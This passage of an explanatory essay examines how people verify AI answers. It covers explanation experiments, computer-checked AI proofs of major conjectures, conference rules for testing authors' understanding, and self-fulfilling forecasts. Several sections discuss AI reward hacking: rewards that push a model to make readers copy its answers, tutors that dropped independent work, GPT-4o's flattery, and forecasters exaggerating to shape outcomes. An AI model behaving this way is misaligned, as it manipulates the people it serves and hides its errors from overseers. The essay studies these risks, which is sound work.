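Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Some participants wrote that they had changed their answer because a source contradicted the AI, while others said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

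People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to whether the answers were right. On a seven-point scale for how well the response justified its answer, explanations without sources averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. With sources, the averages were 5.99 and 5.44, so the ratings reflected correctness slightly better.

Kim and colleagues chose unusually hard questions, which fewer than half of the people in an earlier test had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one. That explains why people who saw no explanations or sources agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. On easier questions, people could use their own knowledge to catch more mistakes.

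Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta said yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer was inconsistent, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. Because there were only three inconsistent explanations, and Kim and colleagues didn't introduce the contradictions deliberately, the questions themselves may account for part of the difference. Participants also rated the inconsistent explanations slightly lower, so training on those ratings would tend to remove contradictions that had helped people notice the errors.

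The layout of an explanation can also affect how accurately people judge it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), 125 university students checked solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read ordinary text. The other three used interactive versions that presented the same reasoning as highlighted steps, simple code or a diagram. Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with the text and 85.6% with the diagram, and the other two formats fell in between.

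However, nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90% and beaten every group. A better measure is whether students could find the faulty step, which they did 66.1% of the time with text and 85.2% with the diagram. The paper prints the same test statistic for three different outcomes, which is almost certainly a mistake, so its claims of statistical significance need checking. The 19-point difference is still large enough to take seriously, but the researchers put a single clear error in each wrong solution, and a real model's mistakes may be harder to isolate.

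Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, similarly divided a model's reasoning into steps that users can check and correct separately. Users found this more useful and easier to work with than ordinary reasoning text. Zhou's test of finding the faulty step is stronger evidence of understanding, because a student can't pass it just by liking the format.

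### Turning the measures into rewards

Trainers could use any of these measures as a reward. Steyvers and colleagues came close to doing so when they chose the cutoffs for their three phrases that brought readers' confidence closest to the facts. For GPT-4o mini, the best rule was to write "I am sure" whenever the model's confidence was above 60%. This worked partly because the model's answers were right somewhat more often than its internal probabilities implied. But few people would say they were sure of something they considered 61% likely, so even with only two cutoffs to adjust, optimizing for readers' beliefs favored wording that misdescribed the model's own confidence. The results were not very sensitive to the cutoffs, so more natural ones might have kept much of the benefit.

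Rewarding an AI for the accuracy of people's decisions would again encourage it to make people copy its answers. If the AI in Kim's experiment were right 90% of the time, copying every answer would raise readers' accuracy from 74.2% (with explanations and sources) to 90%, but they would no longer catch any mistakes. Explanations alone would also earn more reward than sources alone (72.1% against 69.2%), although people with only sources were almost twice as likely to reject a wrong answer. The more accurate the AI is, the more reward it gets for making people agree with it, and sources alone would earn more than explanations alone only if the AI were right less than about 75% of the time.

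Trainers could correct for this by giving extra weight to cases where the AI is wrong, or by testing people later without its help. The experiments by Bean, Steyvers, Kim and Zhou offer little guidance on later testing, because each tested people in a single session, with the AI's answer at hand or fresh in their minds, and so none measured lasting understanding. A reward based on the same tests would have the weakness Macina and colleagues found in their tutors, which stopped assigning independent work because its benefits came too late to count.

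The answers in these experiments also came from models that had not been trained to raise readers' scores, so a person who named the right condition or found the faulty step had probably understood something. A model trained to raise those scores might do so without improving understanding, as the tutors did by giving away solutions. To learn whether the gap can be closed safely, researchers would have to train a model on one group's results, then test other people on questions that the reward never covered, and test them again some weeks later.

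## What systems in use show

In mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct without anyone reading it. By late 2026, AI systems were producing proofs faster than mathematicians could follow them. The field therefore shows what people gain from answers graded only for correctness and what they still lack.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof filled 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. There was no paper to read. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge explained that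 written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at twenty an hour, which is far too fast to follow a proof, would take more than six working years.

Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one. None of these checks required anyone to know why the hypothesis is true. The communities ended the announcement by saying they looked forward to other mathematicians' explanations of the new ideas.

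### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The statement is that $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers whenever $n$ is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

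Real cases are harder to spot. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, many with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with such code and found that in around 38 cases the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, and the checker made no mistake, but a reader who sees Lean code with a paper could easily believe that a computer has checked the main result.

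The gain in trust is still large. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, which Lean relieves by reducing repeated manual checking and letting strangers build on each other's work. Alpöge's proof was unreadable, but it was certified within a day. On the day he released his code, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of a more general form of the same hypothesis, written without AI. That proof was readable, and an expert had been reading it for months, but Torres notes that about eight hours after it was posted, several people had used AI models to identify problems in it.

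People did not yet understand why the results held. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and when she asked the AI model Astra for basic claims, it had to piece them together from all over the text. She could also imagine a wonderful future for mathematicians whose creative ideas AI could check and carry out.

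Human readers can also check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult manuscript as a graduate student in 1985. He felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow could not provide any.

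### Do explanations follow?

Fortnow doesn't think the AI papers are unusual. Early versions of important human proofs were often messy, and better ones came later. He gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, for which Irit Dinur later found a combinatorial proof. Readers today can also ask an AI when they get stuck.

Some evidence already supports this view. Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one, which led his co-blogger Bill Gasarch to ask why OpenAI hadn't done the same. Five days after the release, Gasarch (2026) explained the strategy of another AI proof in a few lines in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*. That proof shows that it takes at least six colors to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. The AI first showed that any valid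 five-coloring would yield one that is well-behaved in a certain technical sense, and then that no such coloring exists. Gasarch had expected a larger computer search, so even this short sketch gave him information that the theorem alone didn't.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also shrank quickly. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, and Rubinstein confirmed that it passed every check. They also posted an edition meant to be easier to read, which is about four times as long, at 300,000 lines.

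Neither edition is an explanation, but Rubinstein has been writing one with the help of three AI systems. It had 164 pages the day after the announcement and 265 a day later, but it derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright. According to Torres, Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distill the ideas. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, also predicts readable, enlightening accounts, but says they will take time. Meanwhile, Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the same major conjecture about algebraic computation on November 23.

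Checking the code also doesn't guarantee that an explanation of the proof is correct. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's results, on the equations of fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. A reader who trusted the written argument because of the Lean check would be relying on something no computer had checked. A separately trained explainer would have the same weakness, because the Lean check would establish that the theorem is true but not that each step of the explanation is correct.

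The evidence does not show that grading for correctness made these papers hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could show this effect for grade-school mathematics because they compared the same model before and after training. Nobody has published such a comparison for the systems behind the new proofs. Fortnow's impression is that Claude may be worse than OpenAI's model at proving theorems but is better at writing them up. If so, some of the difficulty comes from how a particular system writes and could be removed without changing the mathematics.

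### Testing the people who submit the proofs

Academic institutions have begun to test understanding separately from correctness. The committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. Such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions at the conference.

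For STOC 2027, the committee limited each author to five papers, made authors' names and submissions public, and allowed both authors and reviewers to use AI. It also required a video for each paper. The *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20- to 30-minute talk by an author who is visible on screen. AI may help with the slides, but the talk must show the author's own understanding of the main ideas and difficulties. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

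The instructions are less clear about how much the video matters. It is supplementary, and reviewers don't have to watch it, but they can reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The previous two meetings each drew about 800 submissions, and *STOC 2027 Submissions* lists 1,665 papers. At 20 minutes each, the videos for those papers would run for 555 hours.

STOC has asked authors for video talks since 2020, originally because of the pandemic, according to Huiberts's *The STOC Video* (2026). Their use in deciding which papers to accept is new. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow expects the new rule to confirm that at least one author understands each paper and to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. He also worries that it will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers. A fluent author could rehearse an AI-written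 script, although Fortnow thinks viewers would easily notice.

A video is a weaker test than Armstrong's exam because the author chooses what to say and nobody asks questions. A hiring proposal quoted in *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) comes closer to the exam. A group of theory faculty recommends that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any number of earlier ones, and examine more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. The group suggests a "chalk talk" (a talk at a blackboard) or longer technical interviews. In either, an interviewer can interrupt and ask about a case the candidate hasn't prepared. Fortnow suggests that an AI could conduct such an interview but suspects that departments would feel queasy about it.

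These rules only reward people for understanding. They may still affect whether AI systems are built to be understood, since researchers who have to explain a proof in person will want tools that can explain it to them. The STOC committee calls its rules experiments, and it won't announce its decisions until February 1, 2027.

### Forecasts that hide their own errors

A doctor's forecast can help bring about what it predicts. After a cardiac arrest, doctors estimate whether a comatose patient's brain will recover. If the outlook seems hopeless, the doctors and family may withdraw life support, and the patient dies as predicted.

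In *Association of early withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy for perceived neurological prognosis with mortality after cardiac arrest*, Elmer and colleagues (2016) studied North American patients whose doctors withdrew life support within three days because they expected a poor neurological outcome. From the outcomes of similar patients who stayed on life support, they estimated that 26% would have survived with continued care and 16% would have recovered reasonably well. The doctors earned no reward for making their forecasts come true. The comparison adjusts for differences in the medical records, but doctors may have seen signs of a poor outcome that the records don't contain, so the true figures could be lower.

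The outcomes of a self-fulfilling forecast don't reveal its errors. Suppose doctors forecast death for 100 such patients and withdraw support from all of them. Nearly all die, and the forecasts look almost perfect. By this estimate, 26 would have survived with continued care, which would have shown that the forecasts were too pessimistic. Waiting for more outcomes doesn't help, because every further withdrawal adds another apparent success.

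Training on settled outcomes prevents the AI from gaining by changing an outcome, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the record already contains the effects of earlier forecasts. A model trained on these 100 patients would learn that their condition is almost always fatal. If doctors relied on the model, its forecasts would keep coming true, even though its training never rewarded it for influencing outcomes.

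Successful warnings have the opposite effect and can make a real danger look small in the data. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues describe models trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The models associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where many more of them survived. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that kept them alive. Caruana and colleagues identified the cause from knowledge of hospital practice, not from an experiment.

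Good results after deployment can therefore be misleading. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a medical model can harm patients while still distinguishing well between high-risk and low-risk patients. They also show that a model that is well calibrated before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because its use hasn't changed the outcomes. For a forecast meant to improve treatment, some loss of calibration may be a sign of success.

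Wisconsin's public schools use an early warning system that forecasts each student's risk of dropping out. Officials want to prove the forecasts wrong by helping the students most at risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues examined almost a decade of data and found that the system ranked students accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

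### Markets and elections

In one stock-picking contest, forecasters could benefit from their own influence. From 1988, the *Wall Street Journal* pitted stock analysts against darts thrown at a list of stocks, and invited the most successful analysts back. In *The "Dartboard" Column* (1993), Barber and Loeffler found that in the two days after publication, the analysts' picks rose by over 4% more than market movements would explain, and trading volume doubled. Part of the gain disappeared within 25 trading days. They concluded that the picks contained some real information, but that readers' buying had also pushed up the prices.

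The contest graded analysts by the facts, and publishing their forecasts changed those facts. It also decided which forecasters to keep by how their published forecasts turned out, the kind of selection that consequence-invariant training forbids for AI. But Barber and Loeffler didn't show that analysts picked stocks with readers' reactions in mind, or that the contest favored those who did.

A prediction market, where people bet on future events, can influence an outcome without anyone planning it. In October 2025, people were betting on which words would be said on an earnings call held by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. At the end of the call, the company's chief executive said he had been following the bets and read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking, and Web3." No statistics are needed to show the influence, since he explained what he was doing. Anyone who had bet on those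 words won money as a result, because the bets paid out if the words were spoken, regardless of why.

Elections provide better evidence of cause and effect. Until a reform moved their vote earlier, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from mainland France had revealed the likely winner. In *Exit polls, turnout, and bandwagon voting* (2015), Morton, Muller and colleagues used this change to estimate that knowing the exit poll results reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. Those who still voted were more likely to choose the expected winner. The pollsters had little to gain from this, because the overseas vote was too small to make their national figures look much more accurate.

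Forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning may have a similar effect. In experiments reported in *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes found that such forecasts made people more certain of the result than vote-share forecasts did. They also confused many people and reduced participation in a voting game. Although a game can isolate the effect of a forecast, it doesn't measure how many people stayed home because of one in a real election.

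### Influence that a reward selected for

Nobody has shown that a deployed AI changed an outcome because its training rewarded it for doing so. The closest case is GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI blames partly on a training reward based on users' ratings, but that reward didn't depend on a forecast coming true.

Observation can show that a forecast affects the outcome when some people receive the forecast and others don't, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The French reform made such a comparison possible. It is much harder to learn from observation why the forecaster gave that forecast. In the earlier example, a forecaster that exaggerates to get a better score says 80%, and the event happens 68% of the time. An honest but overconfident forecaster could leave the same record. If the forecast is a fixed point, the record contains no error to investigate.

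To tell these apart, developers could train two copies of a model on the same kind of question, one on outcomes that its published forecasts could change and the other on outcomes they couldn't. If only the first copy learned to exaggerate, the reward for influence would be the likely cause. Developers could also withhold some forecasts at random in normal use to measure the influence itself and reveal hidden errors.

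The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Developers have mostly trained forecasting models on settled questions, where a model can't be rewarded for changing the outcome, and few organizations withhold forecasts to see what would have happened without them.
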